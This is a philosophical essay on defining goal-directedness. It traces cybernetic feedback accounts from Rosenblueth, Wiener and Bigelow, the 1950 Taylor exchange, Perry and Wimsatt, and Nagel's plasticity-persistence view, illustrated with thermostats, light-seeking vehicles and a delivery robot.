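# Defining goal-directedness in artificial systems: homeostasis, directed behaviour and intentional planning

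## Three kinds of behaviour called goal-directed

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends toward a particular outcome, so that people naturally explain the behaviour by naming the outcome. A salmon swims upstream to reach the stream where it hatched, and a thermostat switches the heating on to keep a room warm. The outcome is the goal, whether or not the system reaches it. Philosophers and biologists have argued for most of a century over what such systems share. The argument extended to machines in the 1940s, when Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) held in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right.

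Different fields use "goal-directed" for different things. Most mid-twentieth-century writers applied it to any process that reliably reaches an end point despite disturbances, which includes an insect flying toward a lamp. Researchers who study animal minds use the same insect as a stock example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, because they reserve the term for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal. Okasha (2022) draws attention to this split in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. He searched for articles from 1900 to 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 14,105, of which only 198 were in biology journals. Neuroscience and psychology had the largest share.

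Three simple machines make the differences easier to see.

### A heating controller, a light-seeking vehicle and a delivery robot

A heating controller that holds a room at 20 °C senses only the air temperature at its spot on the wall and stores one number, 20, which engineers call the set point. When the reading falls a little below 20, the controller opens a gas valve and the furnace heats the house faster than the walls lose heat. When the reading rises slightly above 20, the controller closes the valve, the room cools and the cycle starts again. On a colder night, the furnace runs for more of each hour. Keeping a variable near a set point despite disturbances is called regulation. In living bodies it is called homeostasis. For example, the hormones insulin and glucagon keep blood glucose at about 90 mg per 100 ml.

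Even a thermostat can anticipate in a limited sense, although it compares no alternatives. Åström and Murray (2006), in a draft textbook on feedback, point out that heating systems and sensors respond with a delay, so a good thermostat turns the heater off shortly before the room reaches the set point.

The controller works by negative feedback, in which the measured gap between the present state and the goal drives a correction that reduces the gap. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, an engineering textbook chapter, gives the example of a car that is meant to hold 65 mph. If the throttle stays at the angle that suits a level road, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 mph. If the throttle angle in degrees is instead ten times the measured shortfall in miles per hour, the same slope slows the car by about 0.05 mph. However, the car stays about 0.6 mph below its target even on level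 ground, because in this design the throttle opens only when there is a shortfall. A system can therefore be under tight control without reaching its set point exactly.

Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers toward a moving light, and the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg later described a very simple vehicle that does this. The robotics course text *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains the design. The vehicle has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and the wires cross, so the left sensor drives the right motor and the right sensor drives the left. When the light is to the left, the left sensor produces the larger signal, the right motor turns faster and the vehicle turns left, toward the light. If the light moves, the balance between the signals changes and so does the vehicle's course. The vehicle stores no set point, no map and no record of where the light was a second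 ago. If the wires are uncrossed, it veers away from the light.

The light is the vehicle's target. A target is an object or place outside the system that an observer can identify and that the system's behaviour tracks. Directed behaviour adjusts to bring a system to a target, but the term does not imply that the system plans. The vehicle stores no set point, unlike the heating controller, which has a set point but no target. Control engineers make a related distinction between regulators, which hold an output steady, and tracking or servo systems, which follow a changing reference signal.

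The delivery robot differs because it plans, meaning that it chooses actions by comparing the predicted results of alternatives before acting. It has a parcel, an address, a stored map and a reading of its own position. Before it moves, it lists the possible routes and predicts how long each would take. If it predicts nine minutes over the footbridge and fourteen by the road around the park, it takes the footbridge, so its choice depends partly on a prediction about a journey it never makes. Once it is under way, one feedback loop holds its speed near a set point and another steers it toward the next corner, so regulation and directed behaviour both continue while the robot carries out its plan.

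The robot's map is a representation, an inner state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. If workmen closed the footbridge last night, the map still shows it as open, and the robot will set off toward a bridge it cannot cross. The vehicle has no such record, since its signals fade as soon as the light does. The heating controller's dial marks a temperature that the room may not have yet, and philosophers disagree over whether that makes it a representation of the goal.

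An intention not only represents an end or a plan but also commits the agent to it and guides the agent's later choices. Someone who intends to catch the noon train stops weighing whether to travel, turns down lunch at half past eleven and looks for a taxi when the bus doesn't come. A robot that recalculated everything each second, and dropped a delivery whenever another errand scored slightly higher, would have few intentions even though it planned constantly.

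### Goals, functions and purposes

A thing's function can differ from its goal, though people often describe both in the same words. A function is what a thing is for, and many things have a function without pursuing a goal. Okasha observes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, since antlers are a structure and only activities, processes and whole organisms can have goals. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), gives coat pegs and fridge magnets as further examples. He also argues that functions depend on goals, because a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it. On this view, the temperature sensor in a heating system has the function of measuring the air temperature because the system has the goal of keeping that temperature steady.

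A single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright illustrated this in 1973 with freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the course of each day. He wrote that experiments with artificial light can establish that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that oxygen is unlikely to be the reason, and that the leading explanation is that the movement keeps the plankton away from predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because the plankton respond to light but natural selection favoured the movement for a different benefit. A lamp over the tank would presumably send them down even if there were no predators in the water.

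Okasha limits the argument. Wright allowed that a function might also be a later consequence of the goal. If a behaviour brings about its goal and the goal brings about some benefit, reaching the goal promotes survival too, so a biologist could call the goal itself the function. The argument is clearest when the benefit merely accompanies the goal, as Okasha thinks it does in the plankton case.

The distinction also applies to machines. The delivery robot's goal is to reach the address, and its function in the firm that owns it may be to keep delivery costs down. A machine's goal also differs from its designer's purpose. A clock serves its builder's purpose, but as Rosenblueth and colleagues noted, its movement does not tend toward any final condition.

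### Why explanation by ends was suspect

Teleology is explanation by ends. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the purposes of things. The practice is much older. Plato traced the order of nature to a divine craftsman, whereas Aristotle placed the end of a living thing's development within it.

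By the twentieth century many scientists regarded such explanations with suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in its 2026 revision, lists four complaints that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr identified. Teleology seemed to require a special life force and causes that lie in the future, both of which made it seem incompatible with mechanistic explanation. It also seemed to attribute minds to things that have none. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" so that his colleagues could describe goal-directed organisms without accepting Aristotle's final causes. Machines were attractive examples because nobody supposed that a thermostat contained a life force or a mind, though the complaint about future causes applied to machines as much as to animals.

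That complaint is that teleological explanations put a cause after its effect. If the robot leaves the depot at 11:50 in order to be at the address at noon, its arrival explains a departure that happened earlier. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited chiefly for this reason, and that scientists had rejected the useful notion of purpose along with the faulty notion of cause. They therefore proposed to study purpose as a feature of behaviour and leave questions of causation aside.

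Others answered the complaint directly, by finding a cause already in place when the behaviour begins. For human action, the obvious candidate is the agent's intention. For organisms in general, Mayr proposed an evolved program, chiefly genetic, that exists before the process it guides. Tugby adds that a teleological explanation does not require the future event to happen. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and an event that never occurs cannot cause something earlier.

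These replies are sufficient for the three machines. The furnace burns because the controller measured a temperature a moment ago that was below the set point someone chose last winter. The vehicle turns because light is falling on its sensors now. The robot leaves at 11:50 because of a prediction it has already computed, and that prediction would have made it leave even if a van had destroyed it five minutes later.

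But if the future outcome does not cause the behaviour, something about the system or its surroundings must make the behaviour directed at that outcome rather than any other. The main accounts of goal-directedness differ over what that something is.

### What a definition has to do

Critics test these accounts against a small set of difficult cases. In one, a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom and returns there after every nudge, but hardly anyone would say that the bottom is its goal. A definition should exclude the marble and, if regulation is to count as goal-directed, include the heating controller. Bedau warns in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) that if the marble counted, nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium would count too, and the term would distinguish nothing.

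A definition also has to allow for failure. In Tugby's example, a missile that chases a decoy is still directed at the aircraft. Cases where the goal object does not exist are harder to classify. Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up, and a robot on its way to a demolished house is in the same position. Both behave as they would if the place existed, but no signal from it can be guiding them.

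It can also be hard to tell which goal a system has. The textbook chapter on feedback control describes a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire, while someone in the study down the hall sits in the cold. The system's goal could be a warm house or a certain reading at one point on one wall. On most days the two go together, and the behaviour fits either description. The same chapter repeats a story about a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees, and whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The goal is even harder to identify when the behaviour fails, because there is no final result to go by. Tugby recalls nights when his infant son cried and nobody woke, and asks whether the goal of the crying was milk, play or a cuddle.

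Finally, a definition should apply to machines without assuming in advance whether they are goal-directed. A definition that requires conscious wishes excludes the thermostat before anyone has examined it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to accounts based on intention partly because they could not make sense of goals in inanimate systems, but his objection assumes that some inanimate systems have goals. Okasha finds the same problem in Mayr and in most of the traditional debate, whose participants assumed they already knew which cases were genuine and tested their definitions against those cases. It would be fairer to define goal-directedness by a feature that an investigator could look for in the controller, the vehicle and the robot, and that any of them might lack.

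## The view that goal-directedness is control by negative feedback

An investigator can look for negative feedback in any machine, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made it the centre of their account of purpose. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their 1943 paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The seven-page paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

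Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished two ways of studying an object. A functional study examines the object's structure and inner organisation. A behaviouristic study examines only how the object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) relates to its input (any outside event that changes it). They used the behaviouristic method, which let them describe machines and animals in the same terms although the two differ greatly inside.

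### The classification of 1943

They counted as behaviour any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and then divided behaviour step by step.

Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. The object may have received and stored that energy earlier, provided that the present input does not power the output directly. Behaviour is passive when the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on an air current.

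"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, that condition is presumably contact with the ship. All other active behaviour is purposeless, or random. The paper uses a clock, a roulette wheel and a gun to show that not all machines are purposeful. Makers design roulette wheels specifically so that their motion has no purpose. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to what a gun does.

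Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that involves negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but does not involve feedback. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles and alter the movement.

Feedback behaviour may be predictive. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, but there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be, which is a first-order prediction because it involves a single path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, of the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound following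 a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information about distance but none about time. Rosenblueth and colleagues also thought it likely that the nervous systems of rats and dogs rule out third- or fourth-order prediction, whereas humans may be capable of quite high orders. They offered no experiment to support this.

They admitted that each division picks out one interesting feature and groups together everything that lacks it, and that other classifications would work as well for other purposes. For instance, behaviour could be sorted by whether output is proportional to input.

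The light-seeking vehicle fits easily into this scheme, alongside the amoeba. The delivery robot also fits while it steers toward the next corner, but the scheme has no branch for its choice of route, since extrapolating a path does not require comparing alternatives. The heating controller fits less well. It works by negative feedback, but a room at 20 °C has not reached a correlation with another object or event in any obvious sense, and the controller's work has no final condition because it continues all winter. The definition of a goal suits things that pursue and hit other things. W. Ross Ashby, another cyberneticist, later took regulation as his model instead and built a machine he called the homeostat.

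### Interpretation and signals from the goal

The phrase "may be interpreted" seems to let the observer decide whether something has a purpose. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues also called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, which suggests that its purpose doesn't depend on an observer. They conceded that their definition was vague and therefore "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they believed that purpose is a physiological fact in voluntary action. When people decide to drink from a glass, they choose the action without commanding each muscle separately. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain activates the output pathways without producing a purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that this is why physiology had largely failed to explain voluntary movement.

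This defence relies on facts about the inside of the body, which their method was supposed to leave out. A more modest reading, on which "intrinsic" describes where the evidence for a purpose is found, removes much of the conflict. To find out what a gun is aimed at and why, an observer has to study the person holding it. A torpedo turns toward the ship each time the ship turns, so the observer needs to study only the torpedo and the ship. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects that this reading is far from the traditional meaning, on which an artefact's purpose is extrinsic because its maker or user gives it that purpose. Someone chose ships as the torpedo's targets, so its purpose would traditionally be extrinsic. Nahas argues that the 1943 definition makes it unclear what an extrinsic purpose would be.

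The paper is also inconsistent about feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an object needs signals from its goal at some time in order to reach it. Yet in the same paragraph they introduced purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog starts the snake's strike, whereas signals from the ship keep correcting the torpedo's course.

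His suggestion explains the snake, which sees the frog before moving. But a starting signal corrects no error, so it is not negative feedback as they had just defined it. The suggestion does not explain another of their examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. No signal from the object reaches this machine. Somebody who knew where the object was must have aimed the machine, so it resembles the gun they had excluded.

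The paper therefore supports a narrower claim than readers often remember. Rosenblueth and colleagues used negative feedback to define what they called teleological behaviour, which is only one kind of purposeful behaviour. They defined purposeful behaviour itself only loosely.

### When correction makes the error grow

Control by negative feedback does not guarantee that a system will reach its target. Suppose a machine measures its error, which is its signed distance from the target, and each step subtracts *k* times that error. Each error is then (1 − *k*) times the last, so after *n* steps the error is (1 − *k*)ⁿ times the original. The table starts from an error of 8, and a minus sign means the machine is on the far side of the target.

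| *k* | Next three errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 | The machine approaches from one side |
| 1.5 | −4, 2, −1 | It overshoots each time, but by less |
| 2.5 | −12, 18, −27 | It overshoots each time, and by more |

The error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 1, the machine reaches the target in one step, and if *k* is 2, the error alternates between 8 and −8 for ever.

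Rosenblueth and colleagues described the case in the bottom row using a light-following machine that overshoots badly when the light moves. The light then stimulates it even more strongly from the other side, which turns it back. If it overshoots again, the swings grow and it misses the light. They attributed the growing swings to a lack of damping, which is whatever weakens the swings, and said that the feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. Positive feedback adds to a deviation instead of reducing it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter in Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, gives the example of the howl produced when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker.

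In the table, the correction always points toward the target, so it never becomes positive in this sense. When *k* is 2.5, it is too large. A delay can make the correction point away from the target. Suppose that *k* is 1.5 but the machine acts on a reading that is one step old. If its first two errors are both 8, the next five are −4, −16, −10, 14 and 29. When the error is −4, the machine is still responding to the earlier 8, so it moves further from the target. Without the delay, the same value of *k* brought the error to −1 in three steps.

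The comparison with machines led to a medical hypothesis. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they try to pick up a pencil and then oscillate uncontrollably. Rosenblueth replied that doctors knew the condition as purpose tremor and often associated it with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The 1943 paper describes such a patient carrying a glass of water from a table to his mouth. His hand swings more and more widely as the glass comes nearer, until the water spills, but at rest he shows no obvious disturbance. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The resemblance between the patient and an oscillating machine was a reason to investigate that hypothesis, but it could not show that every purpose works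 in the same way.

A machine with *k* at 2.5 never reaches its final condition, and neither does the patient. But the machine's errors alternate in sign and each correction is proportional to the error, so someone with enough measurements could still work out its goal. A definition of goals based on control by error can therefore identify the goal of behaviour that fails, as long as there is something from which to measure the error.

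### Taylor's objections

Wiener's book brought new readers to the essay, and in October 1950 the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed an exchange about it. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, called the essay highly original and provocative in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), but criticised nearly all its definitions.

Some of his criticisms concerned wording. He noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. He also observed that Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it. He took it to mean some mutual relation between two things.

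This relation is so loose that a machine can very easily have a goal. Nahas reports two of Taylor's examples. In one, someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel so that it tends to stop in one place. In the other, a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, so the final position of its hands coincides with the new year. Both machines would become purposeful under the 1943 definition, although the same paper presents the roulette wheel and the clock as machines without purpose.

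Taylor also objected that people seek things that do not exist. This is a problem for the definition of a goal, because an object cannot reach a correlation in space with something that is not there. It is also a problem for explaining the search by feedback, because feedback depends on signals from the goal. Someone who searches an empty drawer for a pin receives signals from the drawer but none from a pin.

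A further criticism was that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. Every process has some result, so an observer who is free to choose any result as the goal can make almost any process look goal-directed.

### The car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed his targets, including their use of "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in their original paper. In their best-known argument, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked whether replacing the human driver with mechanical sense organs and controls would make any important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour.

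The example is a good objection to inferring purposes from behaviour in people but not in machines. If the car turns whenever the man turns, and speeds up when he runs, the evidence is the same in both versions. As Nahas reports, Rosenblueth and Wiener held that an observer must be able to recognise purpose "from the nature of the act", without speculating about the structure of whatever is acting.

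However, the evidence fits more than one purpose. A driver who wanted only to frighten the man, and meant to brake at the last moment, might drive in exactly the same way until then. Taylor pointed out in his rejoinder that people do not need to infer their own purposes from watching their behaviour. The driver knows whether he means to brake. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of a purpose without being the purpose itself, and the car example does not rule this out.

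Rosenblueth and Wiener's appeal to feedback is a good answer to the stopped-clock objection, even if their definition of a goal is not. The clock's movement did not depend on how far its hands were from midnight. If someone turned the stopped hands back to ten o'clock, they would stay there, whereas a torpedo knocked off course turns back toward the ship.

For the weighted roulette wheel, they instead revised their classification. Nahas notes that they now allowed for passive purposeful behaviour and gave the weighted wheel and the compass needle as examples. In effect they accepted the consequence that Taylor had presented as absurd. They also gave up the useful 1943 restriction of purpose to active behaviour, which had excluded anything that gravity or magnetism moves. Without it, the marble in the bowl is as purposeful as the weighted wheel, which settles with its heavy side down for much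 the same reason. Bedau adds the damped pendulum, which returns to rest at the bottom of its arc after every gust of wind.

The car example doesn't answer the objection about absent goals, because the man is on the road in front of the car. If he goes into a house, a human driver may keep looking for him, but a car that only tracks his position has nothing to track. An engineer could give the car a stored description of the man and a routine for searching the streets. The description would then explain what the car was searching for, and feedback from the man would play no part until the car found him. A defender of the feedback view could instead count only the searching movements as goal-directed, since each is steered toward a street corner that exists, but this would leave out the man the car is searching for.

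Taylor acknowledged that the reply had clarified the original position and removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted the complaint that he had offered no account of purpose himself, and supplied one based on belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold, even though he had never thought about it.

### Perry's earlier version

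Taylor also pointed out that the thesis was more than thirty years old. In 1917 Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher at Harvard, had reviewed a virtually identical view and used the same examples. These included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor, whose spinning weights move apart when the engine runs too fast and so reduce the flow of steam.

Nahas traces this history in more detail. Perry distinguished three kinds of adjustment. An organism or machine may restore an equilibrium, as a thermostat does; create and maintain a new one, as in growth; or act before a disturbance arrives. In every case the response changes with the circumstances so that the result stays the same. Edwin Holt, a colleague of Perry's, had already imagined a swimming creature with two light-sensitive spots, each driving a fin on the opposite side of the body. It swims toward the light because it has the same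 crossed connections as the light-seeking vehicle.

Wiener had attended seminars by both men as a student and had corresponded with Perry, but Nahas calls the evidence that they influenced the leading cyberneticists limited and circumstantial.

Perry considered the view carefully and was not convinced that such adjustments amount to purpose. He allowed that the word might be useful for them, but argued that when an organism's response happens to offset a change in its surroundings, this does not show that the response occurs *in order to* offset it. He thought it made sense to speak of purpose once an animal learns by trial and error. An animal that keeps trying has a lasting tendency that determines what will count as success, and it adopts particular actions because they lead to that success, so the actions are means and the success is an end. A thermostat does not learn in this way, because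 it does not try different ways of warming a room and keep the one that works.

Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that Perry was describing one complicated kind of purpose and that simpler kinds exist. They would still need an account of means and ends, and according to Nahas, the 1943 paper cannot accommodate one.

Perry also discussed the problem of the absent object in 1918. He wrote that someone hunting for a pin is not after any particular pin and can keep hunting when there is no pin to find. He compared the missing pin to a hypothetical key that would fit an actual lock. This account allows for searches that fail, but it places the goal in some tendency of the searcher rather than in the surroundings. An observer then has to infer the goal, and Nahas complains that Perry never made clear what such a tendency is.

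### What counts as feedback

Both sides of the 1950 exchange accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. William Wimsatt, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought the concept needed closer examination. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1970), he observed that critics such as Taylor had mostly attacked the word "teleological" and the practice of treating a system as a black box whose contents do not matter.

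The marble shows how hard it is to say what counts as negative feedback. Taylor had paraphrased negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object and opposing whatever it is doing. A marble rolling up the side of a bowl fits this description, because a growing force pushes it back down. With suitable friction, each swing will carry it half as far from the bottom as the one before. If it starts 8 cm from the bottom, its turning points will be at −4, 2 and −1 cm, the same figures as in the table for a machine with *k* at 1.5. An investigator who had only a record of positions could not tell whether it came from a marble or from a machine that measures its error.

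Even in a real control device, whether there is a feedback loop can depend on where someone draws the system's boundary. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes the tank of a flush toilet, in which a float falls with the water and opens a valve, then rises as the tank refills and closes it. According to the chapter, the valve in a sense turns itself off, because its opening eventually causes its closing. If the valve is the object of study, there is a feedback loop between it and its surroundings, because its effect on the water returns to it through the float. When the whole tank is the object instead, the float's signal never leaves it, and an outside observer sees only a water level that drops and recovers.

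This result is awkward for a behaviouristic definition. Nahas emphasises that Rosenblueth and colleagues defined negative feedback through externally observable inputs and outputs, without appeal to internal structure. They also left causation aside. But a feedback loop is naturally understood as a circle of causes, as *The Engineering of Purpose* presents it, and to find one, an investigator has to know which parts affect which others.

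An experimenter can recover some of this information without opening the machine, by changing the reading but not the state it measures. If someone holds an ice pack against the heating controller's sensor, the furnace lights even though the room is warm. If someone pushes down the float in a full toilet tank, water runs in even though none is needed. This test cannot be applied to the marble, because it has no reading separate from its position. The only way to change what acts on the marble is to move it or alter the bowl or the forces on it. The same is true of the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel in that neither has a separate reading to change. If feedback requires a measurement that can be wrong, all three fall outside the definition, and Rosenblueth and Wiener did not need to count the weighted wheel and the compass needle as purposeful.

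With this requirement, the definition covers the heating controller, the torpedo and the light-seeking vehicle, which will turn off course if someone holds a lamp close to one sensor. It also covers the toilet tank, so anyone who thinks a toilet tank has no goal must add another condition. It still excludes the snake's strike and the search for a pin that is not there.

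## The view that goal-directedness is flexible and persistent behaviour

Some philosophers thought that goal-directed systems might have more in common in what their mechanisms achieve than in the mechanisms themselves, such as negative feedback. A torpedo can reach a ship from many directions and recover when a wave knocks it off course. A human body stays at about 37 °C in summer and winter. Gerd Sommerhoff developed this idea in *Analytical Biology* (1950), Richard Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Ernest Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Braithwaite relied on patterns of behaviour alone, whereas Sommerhoff and Nagel added conditions about how a system is organised. Nagel later called the approach the system-property view.

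On this view, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts currently work together. Natural selection may explain why an animal's kidneys are organised as they are, and an engineer's plans may explain the organisation of a torpedo, but neither history is part of what makes the system goal-directed. Tugby (2024) points out in *The property of goal-directedness* that a system that came together by accident could therefore have a goal. A machine could also have a goal that its designer never intended, as when a weapon turns out to hunt innocent people.

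This view is attractive partly because it applies to organisms and machines in the same terms. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, this is the main reason Nagel preferred it to its rivals. It might also define goals without mentioning purposes. A definition based on the designer's intentions could not do that, because an intention is already directed at an end.

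### Plasticity and persistence

A system has plasticity with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It has persistence if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is any change, inside or outside the system, that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. These definitions refer only to outcomes, changes and their effects.

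The delivery robot shows plasticity when it reaches the same address from two different depots, and persistence when it finds the footbridge closed and goes round by the road. The heating controller brings the room from 12 °C to 20 °C, and runs the furnace for longer when someone opens a window. The controller is persistent only within a range, because the furnace may be too weak to keep up if someone leaves the front door open on a cold night.

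Nagel stated the idea more formally, in an analysis that Tugby reconstructs. Let *S* be a system in some state *G*, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be the parts on which *G* depends. Suppose that a change in *A* would take *S* out of *G* if *B* and *C* stayed as they were. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. *S* is directively organised toward *G* if *B* and *C* respond to a primary variation so that *S* returns to *G* or moves back toward it. The definition does not specify the mechanism that produces the response. It can also cover changes in the surroundings, which count as another source of variation.

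Nagel's example was the system that keeps mammalian blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it. After an animal drinks, its kidneys remove more and its muscles release less, until the water content is near 90% again. After it sweats, its kidneys remove less and its muscles release more.

Braithwaite and Nagel both allowed for degrees of goal-directedness. A system is more goal-directed if it can compensate for a wider range of disturbances. This avoids having to set an arbitrary number of disturbances as the boundary between systems that are goal-directed and those that aren't.

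### The independence condition and the marble

The marble in the bowl is both flexible and persistent in its behaviour, since it returns to the bottom from any point on the side. Nagel therefore added a third condition, that the variables involved must be independent of one another. At a given moment, and within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others.

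The water content of blood meets this condition. Just after the animal drinks, its blood may be 91% water while its kidneys are still working at the rate that suited 90%. No law of nature prevents that combination or any similar one. The two quantities match a little later only because the body connects them.

The marble, by contrast, can't be displaced even briefly without the force that corrects it, because its displacement fixes that force at every instant. In a round bowl, the force pushing the marble back along the slope equals its weight times its horizontal distance from the centre, divided by the bowl's radius. If the radius is 10 cm, the force is a fifth of the marble's weight at 2 cm and two-fifths at 4 cm.

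Bedau thinks the condition fails however one interprets it. He considers several versions and finds a problem with each.

| What must be independent | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length varies with the temperature |
| Two restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| Two restoring forces that work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds directly only to the blood |
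| The disturbing and restoring forces | Well-functioning goal-directed systems fail, because they keep these forces in balance |
| The disturbing and restoring forces, apart from any balance the system itself creates | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |

The objection about balance overlooks timing, because Nagel's condition concerns the values at a single moment and healthy kidneys take time to balance what the animal drinks. Bedau's objection about the broken bowl responds to Nagel's remark that when a steam-engine governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can stand at any angle whatever the engine's speed. The disconnected governor differs from the broken bowl because it still has arms whose angle can vary independently, whereas the marble is left on a table and the slope under it still fixes the force on it. On a fair reading, then, the condition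 does exclude the marble.

This view counts some systems as goal-directed that it should exclude. Suppose a hard winter kills half the hares in a valley. Some of the lynxes that eat them starve, and with fewer lynxes the hares recover. If hares become unusually common, the lynxes multiply and bring the number down. The valley returns to roughly the same number of hares from many starting points, and any number of hares can coexist for a while with any number of lynxes. The valley therefore meets all three conditions, yet few people would say that it has the goal of containing a certain number of hares.

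The condition is also hard to reconcile with the claim that goal-directedness is a present property of the system. Suppes reports that Nagel counted variables as independent if no *known* law of nature connects them, and accepted that this made the classification depend on the state of science. A new discovery in physics could then change whether a torpedo counts as goal-directed without changing anything inside it. Nagel was aware that such classifications shift, and noted in 1961 that people had once thought the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke were goal-directed.

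Bedau concludes that the missing ingredient is value. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ that contains a marble-like object in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in a kitchen, but its movement now benefits the creature by helping it stay upright, which is one of its goals. A defender of Nagel can accept the example but reply that the marble only indicates which way the creature is leaning. The creature shifts its weight in response, from many postures and after many kinds of push, so the whole creature is plastic and persistent with respect to standing up. Bedau answers a cruder version of this defence, rightly observing that a solar system can be very complicated and still have no goals. But the defence given here depends on what the larger system does, not on how complicated it is.

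Another option is to accept the marble as slightly goal-directed. Tugby thinks this deserves to be taken seriously, since the marble recovers from only a narrow range of disturbances and doesn't return to the bowl once someone has taken it out. Anyone who accepts degrees of goal-directedness can place it near the bottom of the scale. But nearly every process that settles down would then be somewhere on the scale, which is the problem Bedau identified.

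### The cat at the empty mousehole

A more serious difficulty arises when a system never reaches its goal. Nagel and Braithwaite identified a system's goal from the outcome it reaches in varied conditions. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories because they make no provision for this kind of failure.

Israel Scheffler, another critic, pointed out in 1963 that Braithwaite could drop the requirement of success but would then face a new problem. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We would normally say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching is just as consistent with waiting for a bird. Once success is no longer required, an indefinite number of goals fit what the cat does. If a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits many goals, then nothing makes one of them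 the cat's real goal, so the problem is not just a lack of evidence.

A defender of the system-property view wants to explain goals without using intentions, so they cannot explain the cat's goal by saying that it intends to catch a mouse. That explanation would also fail for a torpedo that misses, because a torpedo has no intentions.

The obvious fix is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if the cat would chase a mouse that appeared, adjust to its movements and catch it. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in a situation that may never arise. Nagel sometimes used counterfactuals himself, as when he said that if the blood had contained more or less water, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have behaved differently to match.

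Tugby argues that the repair has the same problem as attempts in metaphysics to define dispositions, such as fragility, by counterfactuals. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, which it much prefers, and the cat would ignore the mouse. The counterfactual is then false even though the cat is crouching to catch a mouse, because the circumstances that would test this goal would also remove it.

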